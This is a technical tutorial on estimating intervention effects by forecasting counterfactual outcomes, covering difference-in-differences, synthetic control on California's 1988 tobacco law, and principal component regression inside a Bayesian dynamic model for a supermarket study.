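# Forecasting what treated units would have done without an intervention, using principal components of control series

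## Estimating an effect by forecasting what would have happened

Counterfactual forecasting estimates the effect of an intervention, such as a new tax or a change in how a shop runs, on the units that received it. It suits cases where nobody randomised the intervention and only a few units, often just one, got it. Using data recorded over time, the analyst learns from the period before the intervention how the treated unit moved in relation to untreated units, and uses that relation to forecast what the treated unit would have done without the intervention. The estimated effect is the gap between the actual outcome and the forecast. If there are many untreated units, the analyst can first condense their data into a few principal components, which are weighted sums that keep most of the units' common movement, and forecast from those.

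The standard example is a cigarette tax. In November 1988 California voters passed Proposition 99, which from January 1989 added 25 cents to the state tax on a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. Cigarette sales in California averaged 116.0 packs per person a year from 1970 to 1988 and 60.4 packs from 1989 to 2000. But people across the United States were giving up smoking in those years, so the law can account for only part of the 55.6-pack drop. The size of that part depends on how many packs Californians would have bought without the law.

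### The missing outcome

Write $Y_{it}(1)$ for the outcome of unit $i$ in period $t$ with the intervention in force, and $Y_{it}(0)$ for the outcome without it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. Jerzy Neyman introduced them in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin later extended them to data that nobody had randomised. The effect on unit $i$ in period $t$ is

$$\tau_{it}=Y_{it}(1)-Y_{it}(0).$$

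Only one of the two outcomes ever happens. *Six Ways to Evaluate a Policy using R*, a tutorial that runs six methods on the California data, sets the problem out as a table with holes in it. Here are some of its rows, in packs per person a year:

| State and year | Without the law, $Y(0)$ | With the law, $Y(1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| California 1988 | 90.1 | unknown |
| California 1989 | unknown | 82.4 |
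| California 1995 | unknown | 64.4 |
| California 2000 | unknown | 41.6 |
| Nevada 1988 | 134.4 | unknown |
| Nevada 1995 | 113.0 | unknown |

The years up to 1988 form the training period, in which we observe California's $Y(0)$ and can train a model to predict it. The years from 1989 form the evaluation period, in which we observe California's $Y(1)$ but can never observe its $Y(0)$. Nevada passed no such law, so we still observe its $Y(0)$ in the evaluation period and can use it to predict California's.

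The estimated effect is $\hat\tau_{1t}=Y_{1t}(1)-\hat Y_{1t}(0)$, where California is unit 1 and a hat marks an estimate. Actual sales are known, so the error comes from the forecast. If the forecast is five packs too high, the law appears to cut sales by five packs more than it did. Waiting longer helps only to a limited extent. Tierney, Hellmayr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multivariate Bayesian dynamic modeling for causal prediction* that each further week of evaluation adds data about $Y(1)$ only, while the forecast of $Y(0)$ has to reach further ahead and grows less certain.

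### Extrapolation and parallel trends

The simplest forecast uses only the treated unit's own past. In an interrupted time series analysis, the analyst fits a trend to the training period, extends it forward and measures the gap between the forecast and the actual outcomes. A straight line fitted to California's cigarette sales from 1970 to 1988 falls by 1.78 packs a year, and actual sales over the next twelve years averaged 28.3 packs below the extended line. *Six Ways to Evaluate a Policy using R* also tries an ARIMA model, a common forecasting model that predicts a series from its own recent values and changes, and uses a standard criterion to choose the model's exact form. The chosen model fits the accelerating decline of the late 1980s and continues it to 2000. Its forecast therefore falls below actual sales, giving an estimated effect of +4.5 packs, which would mean that the tax rise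 increased smoking. The two estimates differ by almost 33 packs, although both forecasts use the same 19 data points.

This design has another weakness, traditionally called history, which is that some other event may have moved the series at about the same time as the intervention. A better trend model would not fix this. In *Challenges to validity in single-group interrupted time series analysis*, Linden found that California's sales were already falling between 1983 and 1989 at nearly the same rate as afterwards, so the California data alone leave reasonable doubt that the law had any effect. The doubt eased when Linden compared California with Colorado, Idaho and Montana, which had matched its level and trend before the law. After the law, California's sales fell much faster than theirs. Tierney and colleagues, whose model can run with few or no controls, likewise caution that forecasting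 without controls requires substantially stronger assumptions.

The sales in Colorado and Nevada are control series, meaning outcomes over time that the analyst assumes the intervention did not affect. A control series need not measure the same thing as the treated one. In *Estimating the effectiveness of permanent price reductions for competing products*, Menchetti and Bojinov (2022) studied a price cut on cookies at an Italian supermarket chain and used the chain's wine sales as a control. Cheaper cookies are unlikely to change how much wine people buy, but sales of both products respond to general trading conditions.

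Difference-in-differences puts control series to work in the plainest way. It assumes parallel trends: without the intervention, the treated unit would have changed by as much as the controls did. The forecast for the evaluation period is therefore the treated unit's old average plus the controls' change,

$$\hat Y_{1,\text{post}}(0)=\bar Y_{1,\text{pre}}+\left(\bar Y_{\text{con},\text{post}}-\bar Y_{\text{con},\text{pre}}\right).$$

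A simple forecast for California uses Nevada as the only control and compares 1984–1988 with 1989–1993. California's sales were 99.0 packs in the first period. Nevada's sales fell from 143.1 to 121.8 packs between the two periods, and subtracting the same 21.3 packs from California's gives a forecast of 77.7. Actual sales were 72.0, so the estimated effect is −5.7 packs, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In *Synthetic Difference in Differences*, Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2018) used 38 control states and data from 1970 to 2000, and estimated an effect of −27.4 packs with a standard error of 16.4.

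They rightly do not believe that figure. Difference-in-differences allows for a gap of any size between California and the other states, but only if the gap stays constant, and this one was already changing. California and the rest of the country smoked about equally in the early 1970s. Sales in California then peaked and began to fall late in the decade while sales elsewhere were still rising, and by 1988 the rest of the country was buying about 27% more per person. A forecast in which California changes by the same amount as the average state therefore counts a divergence that was already under way as an effect of the law. Linden (2026), in *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis*, notes more generally that even with a control group, unmeasured factors that change over time can distort the comparison, and proposes adding a second control group.

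### A California built from other states

In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (2010), Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller built a synthetic control for California rather than looking for a state, or a plain average of states, that ran parallel to it. A synthetic control is a weighted combination of control units whose weights make it track the treated unit before the intervention. They excluded the District of Columbia and eleven states that had introduced large tobacco programmes or steep cigarette taxes of their own, which left 38 states as candidates.

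Number California 1 and the controls 2 to $J+1$. Let $X_1$ be a column of California's characteristics before the law. This study used seven: the retail price of cigarettes, income, the share of people aged 15 to 24, beer consumption, and cigarette sales in 1975, 1980 and 1988. Let $X_0$ hold the same characteristics for the controls, one column per state. The weights $W=(w_2,\dots,w_{J+1})'$ solve

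$$\min_{W}\;(X_1-X_0W)'\,V\,(X_1-X_0W)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_j\ge 0,\;\;\sum_{j=2}^{J+1}w_j=1.$$

The diagonal matrix $V$ sets how much a mismatch on each characteristic counts. Each candidate $V$ implies a best $W$, and Abadie and colleagues chose the $V$ whose synthetic California came closest to California's actual sales over the training period. The counterfactual forecast for any later year is $\sum_j w_jY_{jt}$, the weighted average of the control states' actual sales in that year.

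Five states received positive weight: Utah (0.334), Nevada (0.234), Montana (0.199), Colorado (0.164) and Connecticut (0.069). The other 33 received zero. In 1988, sales were 91.6 packs per person in the weighted combination of these states, compared with 90.1 in California and 114.2 in the average control state.

Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one keeps the forecast within the range of outcomes in real states, so the method cannot extrapolate. It also lets readers see which states the forecast relies on and argue about whether they belong. But some units cannot be matched under these constraints. New Hampshire had the highest sales of any control state in every year before the law, so no weighted average of the others could equal its sales. When the study tried to build a synthetic New Hampshire, the mean squared error over the training period was 3,437, against about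 3 for California. Abadie and colleagues advise against using a synthetic control in such a case, and researchers can see the poor fit before they look at the evaluation period.

Over 1989–2000, real California averaged almost 20 fewer packs per person a year than synthetic California, a reduction of about 25%, and by 2000 the gap had reached 26 packs. To judge whether chance could produce such a gap, the study ran a placebo test, repeating the whole analysis for each of the 38 control states as if that state had passed the law. For each state, it divided the mean squared error after 1988 by the mean squared error before, so that a state with a poor fit throughout would not stand out. California's ratio was about 130, the largest of the 39. If the law had been assigned to a state at random and had no effect, the probability of California having the largest ratio would be 1/39, or 0.026. This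 is a useful benchmark, although states do not pass tobacco laws at random.

Spillovers, meaning effects of the law on the control states, could bias the estimate in either direction. If anti-smoking feeling spread from California to the control states, people there smoked less than they otherwise would have, and the estimate is too small. If smugglers brought cheaper cigarettes into California, recorded sales there fell by more than smoking did, and the estimate is too large. Abadie and colleagues judged both problems unlikely to be severe.

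Later work supports the direction of the effect more firmly than its size. Arkhangelsky and colleagues estimated an effect of −19.8 packs with a synthetic control, but −13.4 (standard error 7.6) with their own estimator, which also weights the years and allows a constant gap between the synthetic state and the real one. *Robust Synthetic Control* (2017) found California a clear outlier among its placebos until about 1995, and raised the possibility that the classical method had overestimated the effect. *A L-infinity Norm Synthetic Control Approach* (2025) compares several weighting schemes, including some that spread the weight over many more states, and reports consistently negative effects.

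### Shared movements

Why should Utah and Nevada know anything about California? The usual justification is a factor model, in which every series is a sum of a few movements common to all units, plus noise. Abadie and colleagues write the outcome without the intervention as

$$Y_{it}(0)=\delta_t+\theta_tZ_i+\lambda_t\mu_i+\varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $\delta_t$ is a movement that affects every unit equally, such as a nationwide change in habits. $Z_i$ holds characteristics of unit $i$ that the analyst can measure, with effects $\theta_t$ that may vary over time. The factors $\lambda_t$ are shared movements that nobody measures directly, and the loadings $\mu_i$ measure how strongly unit $i$ responds to each. Growing awareness of the health risks of smoking might be one such factor, with a larger loading in California than in Kentucky. The last term, $\varepsilon_{it}$, is noise specific to one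 unit in one period. If $\lambda_t$ never changes, $\lambda_t\mu_i$ is a fixed gap between units, and the model reduces to the one behind difference-in-differences.

The factors $\lambda_t$ vary over time but are common to all units, so the factors that influenced California's sales in 1995 also influenced the recorded sales in Utah and Nevada. We can therefore use control series to see how the shared factors moved after 1988, instead of guessing by extrapolating a trend. This requires that the intervention did not affect the controls and that their relationship to the treated unit would have lasted without the intervention.

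A small invented example shows how the weights use this. Suppose there is one factor and no noise, two control units have loadings of 1 and 3, and the treated unit has a loading of 2. If the factor rises by 10 in the evaluation period, the controls rise by 10 and 30. Their equally weighted average rises by 20, as the treated unit would have without the intervention. The analyst can't observe the loadings, but weights can hardly reproduce the treated unit through a long training period without also reproducing its loadings. Abadie and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that a bound on the forecast's bias shrinks towards zero as the training period lengthens. If the treated unit's loading were 4 instead, a synthetic control would fail, as it did for New Hampshire, because no average of 1 and 3 without negative weights equals 4. Weights of −0.5 and 1.5 would work, but they would extrapolate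 beyond the controls.

### From many series to a few components

If the weights can take any value, finding them is an ordinary regression of the treated series on the control series. California has 38 control states but only 19 training years, so infinitely many sets of weights match the training data exactly, and they give different forecasts for 1995. One remedy is to use the constraints of the original synthetic control, which push most of the weights to zero.

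A longer series does not automatically help. Tierney and colleagues had 43 control stores in a supermarket study. Set 43 such series against a training period of 52 weeks, and an unrestricted regression has 44 coefficients to estimate, counting the intercept, and eight observations to spare. Even if the control stores had no connection whatever with the treated store, the regression would on average account for 43/51 of its variance, or 84%. The damage appears in the forecast. For independent weeks and normally distributed series, with $n$ training weeks and $k$ predictors,

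$$\frac{\text{variance of the forecast error}}{\text{variance of the noise}}=\left(1+\frac1n\right)\frac{n-2}{n-k-2}.$$

With $n=52$ and $k=43$ the ratio is 7.3, compared with 1.06 for two predictors. With 43 predictors, the squared residuals over the training period average only 8/52, or 15%, of the noise variance, so the fit looks excellent there, but the effect is estimated outside that period. Real weekly sales are neither independent nor normal, but a handful of predictors still forecasts far better than 43, as long as they capture the movements that the treated store shares with the others.

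Principal components are an attempt to find that handful. Subtract from each control series its own mean, and call the result $x_{jt}$ for series $j$ of $c$. The first principal component is the weighted sum

$$f_{1t}=\sum_{j=1}^{c}a_{j1}x_{jt},\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{c}a_{j1}^2=1,$$

with the weights $a_{j1}$ that give $f_{1t}$ the largest possible variance over time. Without the condition on the squared weights, one could inflate the variance at will by doubling them all. The second component solves the same problem with the further requirement that it be uncorrelated with the first, and each later component must be uncorrelated with all those before it.

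If a factor model holds, it makes sense to look for components with large variance. When 43 stores all sell more before a holiday, a sum over the stores counts the holiday rise 43 times, while fluctuations specific to each store partly cancel. The leading components therefore tend to trace the shared movements, and the later ones, which the analyst discards, tend to contain the noise of single stores. Tierney and colleagues treat the selected components as empirical factors that stand in for the $\lambda_t$ of the factor model. The analyst builds the components from the control series alone, then regresses the treated unit's outcomes on the first few, a procedure called principal component regression. Leaving the treated unit out of the first step guards against fitting noise, but the analyst may then discard a movement that matters greatly to the treated unit because it is minor among the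 controls.

This method developed over about two decades. In 2003 Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal estimated what terrorism had cost the Basque economy by comparing the region with a weighted combination of two other Spanish regions, and tried the same technique on Catalonia as a placebo. In 2015 Brodersen and colleagues forecast $Y(0)$ with a Bayesian structural time series model, which adds a drifting level to a regression on control series and produces a full probability distribution. Their prior sets many of the regression coefficients to zero, so the model still selects among individual controls. *Six Ways to Evaluate a Policy using R* applies this model to the California data and estimates an effect of −12.8 packs, with a 95% interval from −32 to +5.7, which is much less certain than the placebo ranking might suggest. In 2019 Agarwal and colleagues showed that *Robust Synthetic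 Control* is equivalent to principal component regression, a much older statistical tool. Tierney and colleagues then combined the two approaches by putting the principal components of the control series into a Bayesian time series model whose coefficients may drift. They forecast all the treated stores together, so that the uncertainty of the total includes errors common to several stores.

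## How principal components of control series become predictors

Tierney and colleagues developed their procedure for a supermarket company that had changed the way some of its stores stocked fresh produce. Sixteen stores in Tennessee made the change, and the 43 control stores were in another part of the state. The procedure has six steps:

1. Put the control series side by side in a table, with one row per period and one column for each of the $c$ control units. The table covers the $T$ periods of training and the $K$ periods of evaluation, so 52 weeks of training and 16 of evaluation give 68 rows.
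2. Extract the first $h$ principal components of the table, where $h$ is much smaller than $T$. Each component is a series that runs through both periods.
3. Use these $h$ series as predictors for every treated unit. The units share the predictors, but each has its own coefficients.
4. Estimate the coefficients from the training period, updating them period by period until period $T$, when the intervention arrives.
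5. Freeze the model at that date. The intervention may affect the treated units' later outcomes, so they must not influence the forecast.
6. Simulate what each treated unit would have done in the evaluation period, using the components' actual values there, and subtract the simulated outcomes from the real ones.

Step 4 also assumes that nobody acted on the intervention before it began. If a store had started rearranging its shelves in the last month of the training period, the coefficients would reflect part of the effect. The company took eight weeks to convert its stores, and Tierney and colleagues left those weeks out of both periods.

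Related methods also take their factors from the control units alone. Generalised synthetic control, one of the methods in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (2025), starts from principal components of the controls. *Probabilistic Causal Panel Analysis* (2026) extracts two factors from the controls by singular value decomposition, the matrix calculation that yields principal components.

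### From components to weights

In an invented example of the regression on components, three controls and one treated unit follow a single factor $\lambda_t$ without noise. Measured as deviations from their training means, the controls are $\lambda_t$, $\lambda_t$ and $2\lambda_t$, and the treated unit is $3\lambda_t$.

| Period | Factor | Control 1 | Control 2 | Control 3 | Treated unit without the intervention |
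|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Training 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Evaluation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | unknown |

The analyst sees the controls and the treated unit's training outcomes, but not the factor. Because the controls always move in the proportions 1 : 1 : 2, the first principal component has weights in those proportions, scaled so that their squares sum to one:

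$$f_{1t}=\frac{x_{1t}+x_{2t}+2x_{3t}}{\sqrt6}.$$

The first component equals −2.45, 0 and 2.45 in the training periods and 4.90 in the evaluation period. It leaves no variation for a second component to explain. Regressing the treated unit on the first component gives a coefficient of $3/\sqrt6$, or 1.22, so the forecast is $1.22\times4.90=6$. If the treated unit's actual value were 7.5, the estimated effect would be +1.5.

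A component is a weighted sum of controls, so a forecast from components is a weighted sum of controls too. If $b_i$ is the treated unit's coefficient on component $i$ and $a_{ji}$ is the weight of control $j$ in that component, the implied weight on control $j$ is

$$w_j=\sum_{i=1}^{h}b_i\,a_{ji}.$$

Here the implied weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which sum to 2, and the forecast is $0.5\times2+0.5\times2+1\times4=6$. The original synthetic control could not reach 6, because no average of 2, 2 and 4 exceeds 4. Principal component regression reaches it by extrapolating. The treated unit never rose above 3 during training, and the forecast is right only if the unit keeps moving three times as far as the factor.

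Many other weights fit the training data equally well. Weights of (1, 1, 0.5), (0, 0, 1.5) and (3, 0, 0) all reproduce −3, 0 and 3, and all forecast 6. Agarwal, Shah and Shen (2020), in *On Model Identification and Out-of-Sample Prediction of Principal Component Regression*, use a standard result that identifies which set the regression picks. Write the training table of controls as $Z=\sum_i s_iu_iv_i'$, where $v_i$ holds the weights of component $i$, $u_i$ is its path over time scaled to length one, and $s_i$ is its size. With $y$ for the treated unit's training outcomes, the implied weights are

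$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\frac{1}{s_i}\,v_i\,(u_i'y).$$

These weights have the smallest sum of squares of all the weights that fit best after the analyst drops the smaller components. This helps when the controls are noisy, because if each control has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the noise in the forecast has variance $\sigma^2\sum_jw_j^2$. This variance is $1.5\sigma^2$ for the weights (0.5, 0.5, 1), but $2.25\sigma^2$ for (0, 0, 1.5) and $9\sigma^2$ for (3, 0, 0). The analyst drops the later components because dividing by a small $s_i$ magnifies any chance resemblance between a component's path and the treated series.

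This calculation in effect cleans the control series before using them. *On Robustness of Principal Component Regression* (Agarwal, Shah and colleagues, 2019) proves that one gets the same forecasts by rebuilding the control table from its $h$ largest components and then running an ordinary regression on all the rebuilt series.

Noise in a predictor pulls its coefficient towards zero, and using the first component instead of a single control reduces this shrinkage. Suppose that the factor in the example has variance 1 and that each control has independent noise of variance 1. In a long training period, a regression on control 1 alone would give a coefficient of 1.5 instead of 3, and the forecast for the evaluation period would average 3 instead of 6. The first component of the three controls has a factor part with variance 6 and a noise part with variance 1, so its coefficient shrinks only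 to 6/7 of its noise-free value and the forecast averages 5.1. With 43 controls that each move one for one with the factor, the coefficient shrinks by only 1/44.

### A regression whose coefficients can drift

Ordinary regression would be enough for step 4 if the relation between treated and control units never changed and the treated units' errors had nothing to do with one another. Tierney and colleagues allow for drift and for correlated errors by using a multivariate dynamic linear model. Let $Y_t$ be the column of outcomes for the $q$ treated units in period $t$, and let $F_t=(1,f_{1t},\dots,f_{ht})'$ hold a constant and the components. The model has an observation equation and a state equation:

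$$Y_t'=F_t'\Theta_t+\nu_t',\qquad \nu_t\sim N(0,\Sigma_t),$$

$$\Theta_t=\Theta_{t-1}+\Omega_t,\qquad \Omega_t\sim N(0,W_t,\Sigma_t).$$

Each column of $\Theta_t$ contains one treated unit's coefficients. The errors $\nu_t$ have a $q\times q$ covariance matrix $\Sigma_t$, which can change over time. In the state equation, the coefficients take a small random step each period. These steps follow a matrix normal distribution, written $N(0,W_t,\Sigma_t)$. The covariance between the steps of two coefficients is the entry of $W_t$ for their predictors times the entry of $\Sigma_t$ for their units. Units with correlated errors therefore have coefficients that tend to drift together. A more general version multiplies $\Theta_{t-1}$ by a matrix that can add trends or seasonal patterns.

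After period $t-1$, a matrix normal distribution with mean $M_{t-1}$ and covariance matrices $C_{t-1}$ and $\Sigma_{t-1}$ expresses the analyst's knowledge of the coefficients. An inverse Wishart distribution, which is a distribution over covariance matrices, does the same for $\Sigma_{t-1}$. It has a scale matrix $D_{t-1}$ and degrees of freedom $n_{t-1}$, which measure how much information about the covariances has built up. Before period $t$, two discount factors between 0 and 1 make this knowledge less certain:

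$$R_t=\frac{C_{t-1}}{\delta},\qquad D_t^*=\beta D_{t-1},\qquad n_t^*=\beta n_{t-1}-(1-\beta)(q-1).$$

The factor $\delta$ applies to the coefficients and $\beta$ to the error covariances. Setting both to 1 keeps the coefficients and covariances constant, which essentially gives ordinary principal component regression. *Bayesian Predictive Decision Synthesis* (2022) uses $\delta$ to set the step size for the coefficients, $W_t=C_{t-1}(1-\delta)/\delta$, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate a separate variance for each coefficient's drift.

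The forecast for period $t$ is then a multivariate t distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with heavier tails than the normal:

$$Y_t\mid\text{data to }t-1\;\sim\;T_{n_t^*}\!\left(M_{t-1}'F_t,\;v_tS_t\right),\qquad v_t=1+F_t'R_tF_t,\qquad S_t=\frac{D_t^*}{n_t^*}.$$

The forecast distribution is centred on $M_{t-1}'F_t$, the usual regression forecast. In $v_t$, the 1 accounts for noise in the new period and $F_t'R_tF_t$ accounts for uncertainty about the coefficients. The second term grows when the components take unusual values. *Bayesian forecasting and scalable multivariate volatility analysis using simultaneous graphical dynamic models* (2016) gives the forecast covariance matrix as $v_tD_t^*/(n_t^*-2)$ when $n_t^*$ exceeds 2.

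When the outcomes of period $t$ arrive, the analyst computes the forecast errors and a column of adjustment weights,

$$e_t=Y_t-M_{t-1}'F_t,\qquad A_t=\frac{R_tF_t}{v_t},$$

and then updates all four quantities:

$$M_t=M_{t-1}+A_te_t',\qquad C_t=R_t-v_tA_tA_t',\qquad n_t=n_t^*+1,\qquad D_t=D_t^*+\frac{e_te_t'}{v_t}.$$

Suppose there is one predictor and no constant, and the predictor equals 2 in some training week. The first treated unit's estimated coefficient is 2.8 and $R_t=0.1$. The forecast is 5.6, $v_t=1+2\times0.1\times2=1.4$ and $A_t=0.2/1.4=1/7$. If the outcome is 6.3, the error is 0.7, the coefficient rises by a seventh of that to 2.9, and $C_t$ is 0.071. Suppose a second treated unit also exceeded its forecast, by 0.4. Then $0.7\times0.4/1.4=0.2$ goes into the entry of $D_t$ that links the two units. If this keeps happening, the estimated covariance between them becomes clearly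 positive.

The discount factor $\delta$ is easier to interpret after some algebra on the update for $C_t$, which gives

$$C_t^{-1}=\delta\,C_{t-1}^{-1}+F_tF_t'.$$

The inverse of $C_t$ measures information about the coefficients. Each new period adds information and multiplies the weight of all earlier information by $\delta$. With $\delta=0.95$, an observation has half its original weight after about 14 weeks and 7% after a year, and the total weight never exceeds that of 20 new weekly observations. Li, Tierney and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional dynamic modelling for causal prediction in multivariate time series*, used $\delta=0.8$ for a trend model of household spending, which halves the weight about every three weeks and caps the total at five. That value would work badly for a regression on several components, because with four components and a constant it would leave only about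 one week of data per coefficient.

The formula for $n_t^*$ follows from how the covariances evolve. The inverse of $\Sigma_{t-1}$ has a Wishart distribution with $n_{t-1}+q-1$ degrees of freedom. Discounting multiplies this total by $\beta$, and subtracting $q-1$ from the result gives $n_t^*$. Li and colleagues show that discounting leaves $D/(n+q-1)$, a standard estimate of the covariance matrix, unchanged while reducing the information behind it.

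The term in $q$ has a practical consequence when there are many treated units. Every period multiplies by $\beta$ and then adds one, so over a long training period $n_t^*$ settles at

$$\frac{1}{1-\beta}-q.$$

With the four series and $\beta=0.95$ used by Li and colleagues, the degrees of freedom of the forecast distribution level off at 16. With 16 treated units they would level off at only 4, and if $\beta$ were 0.9375 or lower, the distribution would eventually cease to exist. The forecast intervals become too wide well before that point. If the true covariances are constant, $D_t^*$ settles at $\beta/(1-\beta)$ times the true matrix. With 16 treated units, a single unit's 95% interval then ends up about 10% too wide for $\beta=0.99$, and about three times as wide as it should be for $\beta=0.95$. The analyst therefore has to keep $\beta$ closer to 1 when there are more treated units.

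The point forecasts do not depend on $\beta$ or on the correlations. Each unit's coefficients respond only to its own errors, so they are the same as those from a separate dynamic regression with the same starting values. The computation is also fast because every step is a short formula. This simplicity requires all treated units to use the same predictors and discount factors, so a treated store with an unusual seasonal pattern cannot have an extra predictor unless every other treated store gets it too. *Bayesian forecasting of multivariate time series* (2019) notes the constraints of this type of model and accordingly recommends it for short-term forecasting of relatively few series.

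The recursions need starting values. Tierney and colleagues took theirs from data recorded before the training period. Li and colleagues averaged the first five weeks to get the starting levels, left those weeks out of the analysis, and chose the other starting values to reflect little prior knowledge.

### Simulating the missing outcomes

At the end of training, the analyst has a distribution for the coefficients and covariances in period $T$. The components' values in the evaluation period are known because the control series are still observed then. The analyst draws one set of outcomes for period $T+1$ from the t forecast distribution, updates the model as if those outcomes had occurred, draws a set for $T+2$ from the updated model, and continues to $T+K$. This gives one possible history of the treated units without the intervention. Repeating this several thousand times gives a sample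 of such histories.

Treating simulated outcomes as data adds no information, but it makes each simulated history consistent from one period to the next. If a unit's true coefficient is lower than the estimate, it is lower in every week of the evaluation period, so the resulting forecast errors do not cancel. Suppose the noise in each of 16 weeks has a standard deviation of 1, and uncertainty about a constant coefficient adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.25. If both errors were independent from week to week, the 16-week total would have a standard deviation of 4.1. Because the coefficient error is the same every week, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{16+16^2\times0.25^2}$, or 5.7.

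Drift in the coefficients adds more uncertainty. With $\delta=0.95$, each week without new treated data adds about 5% of $C_T$ to their variance, as long as the components vary roughly as they did in training. By the sixteenth week, the variance is 84% higher than at the end of training, compared with 16% higher for $\delta=0.99$.

Subtracting each simulated history from the actual outcomes gives a sample of possible effects, and its middle 95% is the interval for the effect. The analyst can do the same for any summary. For the percentage change in a total over time, the calculation for each history is

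$$100\times\frac{\sum_tY_t(1)-\sum_tY_t(0)}{\sum_tY_t(0)}.$$

The percentage change should be calculated separately for each simulated history and then averaged, because averaging the simulated totals first can give a different result. If actual sales were 105 and three simulated totals were 90, 100 and 110, the changes would be +16.7%, +5% and −4.5%, which average 5.7%. Comparing 105 with the average simulated total gives 5%.

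### Adding up the treated units

A company that is deciding whether to extend a change to all its stores cares about the total over stores, and here the correlations matter. For $q$ units whose forecast errors have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and the same pairwise correlation $\rho$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{total})=q\sigma^2\left[1+(q-1)\rho\right].$$

This sum has $q$ variances but $q(q-1)$ covariances, so even weak correlations add up. With 16 units and a correlation of 0.1, the bracket equals 2.5, and the standard deviation of the total is $6.3\sigma$, which is $\sqrt{2.5}=1.58$ times the $4\sigma$ expected under independence. If the analyst wrongly assumed independence, an interval that should run from $-1\%$ to $+6\%$ would run from about 0.3% to 4.7% and wrongly exclude zero.

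Adding treated units does not solve the problem, because the standard deviation of the average over units cannot fall below $\sigma\sqrt\rho$, which is $0.32\sigma$ for a correlation of 0.1. It is $0.40\sigma$ with sixteen units and $0.33\sigma$ with a hundred. Negative correlations make the total more certain than it would be under independence.

Forecast errors can be correlated for several reasons. One is a shock that reaches the treated units but not the controls, such as bad weather in the region where all the treated stores are. The components are another source of correlation. *Matrix Completion, Counterfactuals, and Factor Analysis of Missing Data* (Bai and Ng, 2019) studies a close relative of the method, which estimates the factors from the controls over the whole span and the treated units' loadings from the training period. The paper splits the error in the estimated counterfactual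 into a part due to the factors, a part due to the loadings, and a remainder that becomes negligible. The factor part arises from control-unit noise in a given period, so it affects all treated units at once, in proportion to their loadings, and shrinks as the number of controls grows. The loading part is specific to each unit and recurs throughout the evaluation period, as in the 16-week example above, and only a longer training period reduces it.

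Good controls reduce the correlations as well as the errors. In the Dallas region, where the supermarket company had only three or four control stores, allowing for correlation made the interval for the average effect nearly 2.5 times as wide. If the 11 treated stores there were equally variable, that ratio would imply a typical correlation of about 0.5.

### Scaling the control series

The first principal components mostly reflect the series with the largest variance, and variance depends on the unit of measurement. If an analyst records one store's sales in cents and the others in dollars, the first store's variance rises 10,000-fold and the first component becomes nearly a copy of that store's series. Even when all sales are in dollars, a few large stores can dominate the components. The usual remedy is to standardise each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.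 Bai and Ng describe this as common practice, though not universal.

In the three-control example, standardising makes all three controls identical, so they get equal weights in the component. The forecast is still 6. Translated back to the original units, however, the implied weights change from (0.5, 0.5, 1) to (1, 1, 0.5). The choice makes no difference without noise, but it does once each control has a little noise of its own, too little to alter the components themselves:

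| Standard deviation of the noise in controls 1, 2 and 3 | Noise variance of the forecast, unscaled | Noise variance of the forecast, standardised |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 4.5 | 3 |

(The variances are in units of the noise variance of control 1.)

If all controls are equally noisy, control 3 is the most informative because its response is larger, and it should get the most weight. If noise grows in proportion to size, control 3 is no more informative than the others, and standardising gives the better forecast. Sales usually look more like the second case, because a shop with twice the customers tends to have bigger fluctuations of every kind. But standardising makes the components noisier when enough series contain hardly any shared movement, because it gives a small store whose sales vary almost at random the same variance as a store that follows the market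 closely.

Not every rescaling has this effect. *Probabilistic Causal Panel Analysis* centres and scales its observations by their overall mean and standard deviation before fitting its probabilistic models, which leaves the relative sizes of the series unchanged.

Another option, often a natural one for sales, is to take logarithms, so that a 10% rise before a holiday looks the same in a large store as in a small one. Li and colleagues modelled the logarithm of average spending per household and converted the estimated effect $d$ into a percentage, $100(e^{d}-1)$. Bai and Ng note that analysts first transform each series to remove any lasting trend. Two series that both grow steadily will be highly correlated even if they grow for different reasons, so the first component of untransformed data may be mostly that common trend. If the treated unit was also growing during training, the model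 would then give that component a large coefficient, with little evidence that the growth had the same source.

In both papers above, Agarwal and colleagues decompose the control data without subtracting means and use a regression with no constant. The components then have to account for the level of each series as well as its movements, and the first is often close to an average level. If the series are centred and $F_t$ includes a constant, the treated unit's level can differ from the controls' by any fixed amount.

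### Components that draw on the evaluation period

Every version of the method needs the controls' outcomes after the intervention to compute the components' values in that period. Tierney and colleagues also use those outcomes to define the components, because step 2 extracts the weights $a_{ji}$ from both periods together. This is legitimate in the sense that no treated outcome from the evaluation period enters the calculation. Agarwal and colleagues use the same design in their 2019 paper and call it transductive, meaning that the analyst has all the predictors from the start and lacks only the outcomes to be predicted. For the supermarket data, this design means estimating the weights from 68 weeks instead of 52.

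An analyst can also extract the weights from the training period only and apply them to the later control data. In their 2020 paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate the implied weights $\hat w$ from the training period, clean the evaluation-period controls separately by keeping only their own largest components, and then multiply the cleaned controls by $\hat w$. Li and colleagues also restricted their decomposition to data from before the intervention, but for a different reason. They decomposed spending by 956 households, including 225 that later received heavy promotions, to divide the households into groups. Using later data from those 225 would have let the promotions affect the grouping.

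With no noise and a stable pattern, as in the example, all these choices give a forecast of 6. Their forecasts differ when the controls start to move in a new pattern. Suppose the controls were (2, 2, 0) in the evaluation period instead of (2, 2, 4). The weights (0.5, 0.5, 1) would give a forecast of 2, (1, 1, 0.5) would give 4, and (0, 0, 1.5) would give 0. All three sets fit the training data perfectly, so those data can't be used to determine which is right. The 2020 paper rules out such cases by assuming subspace inclusion, meaning that the patterns across controls after the intervention are combinations of patterns seen before it.

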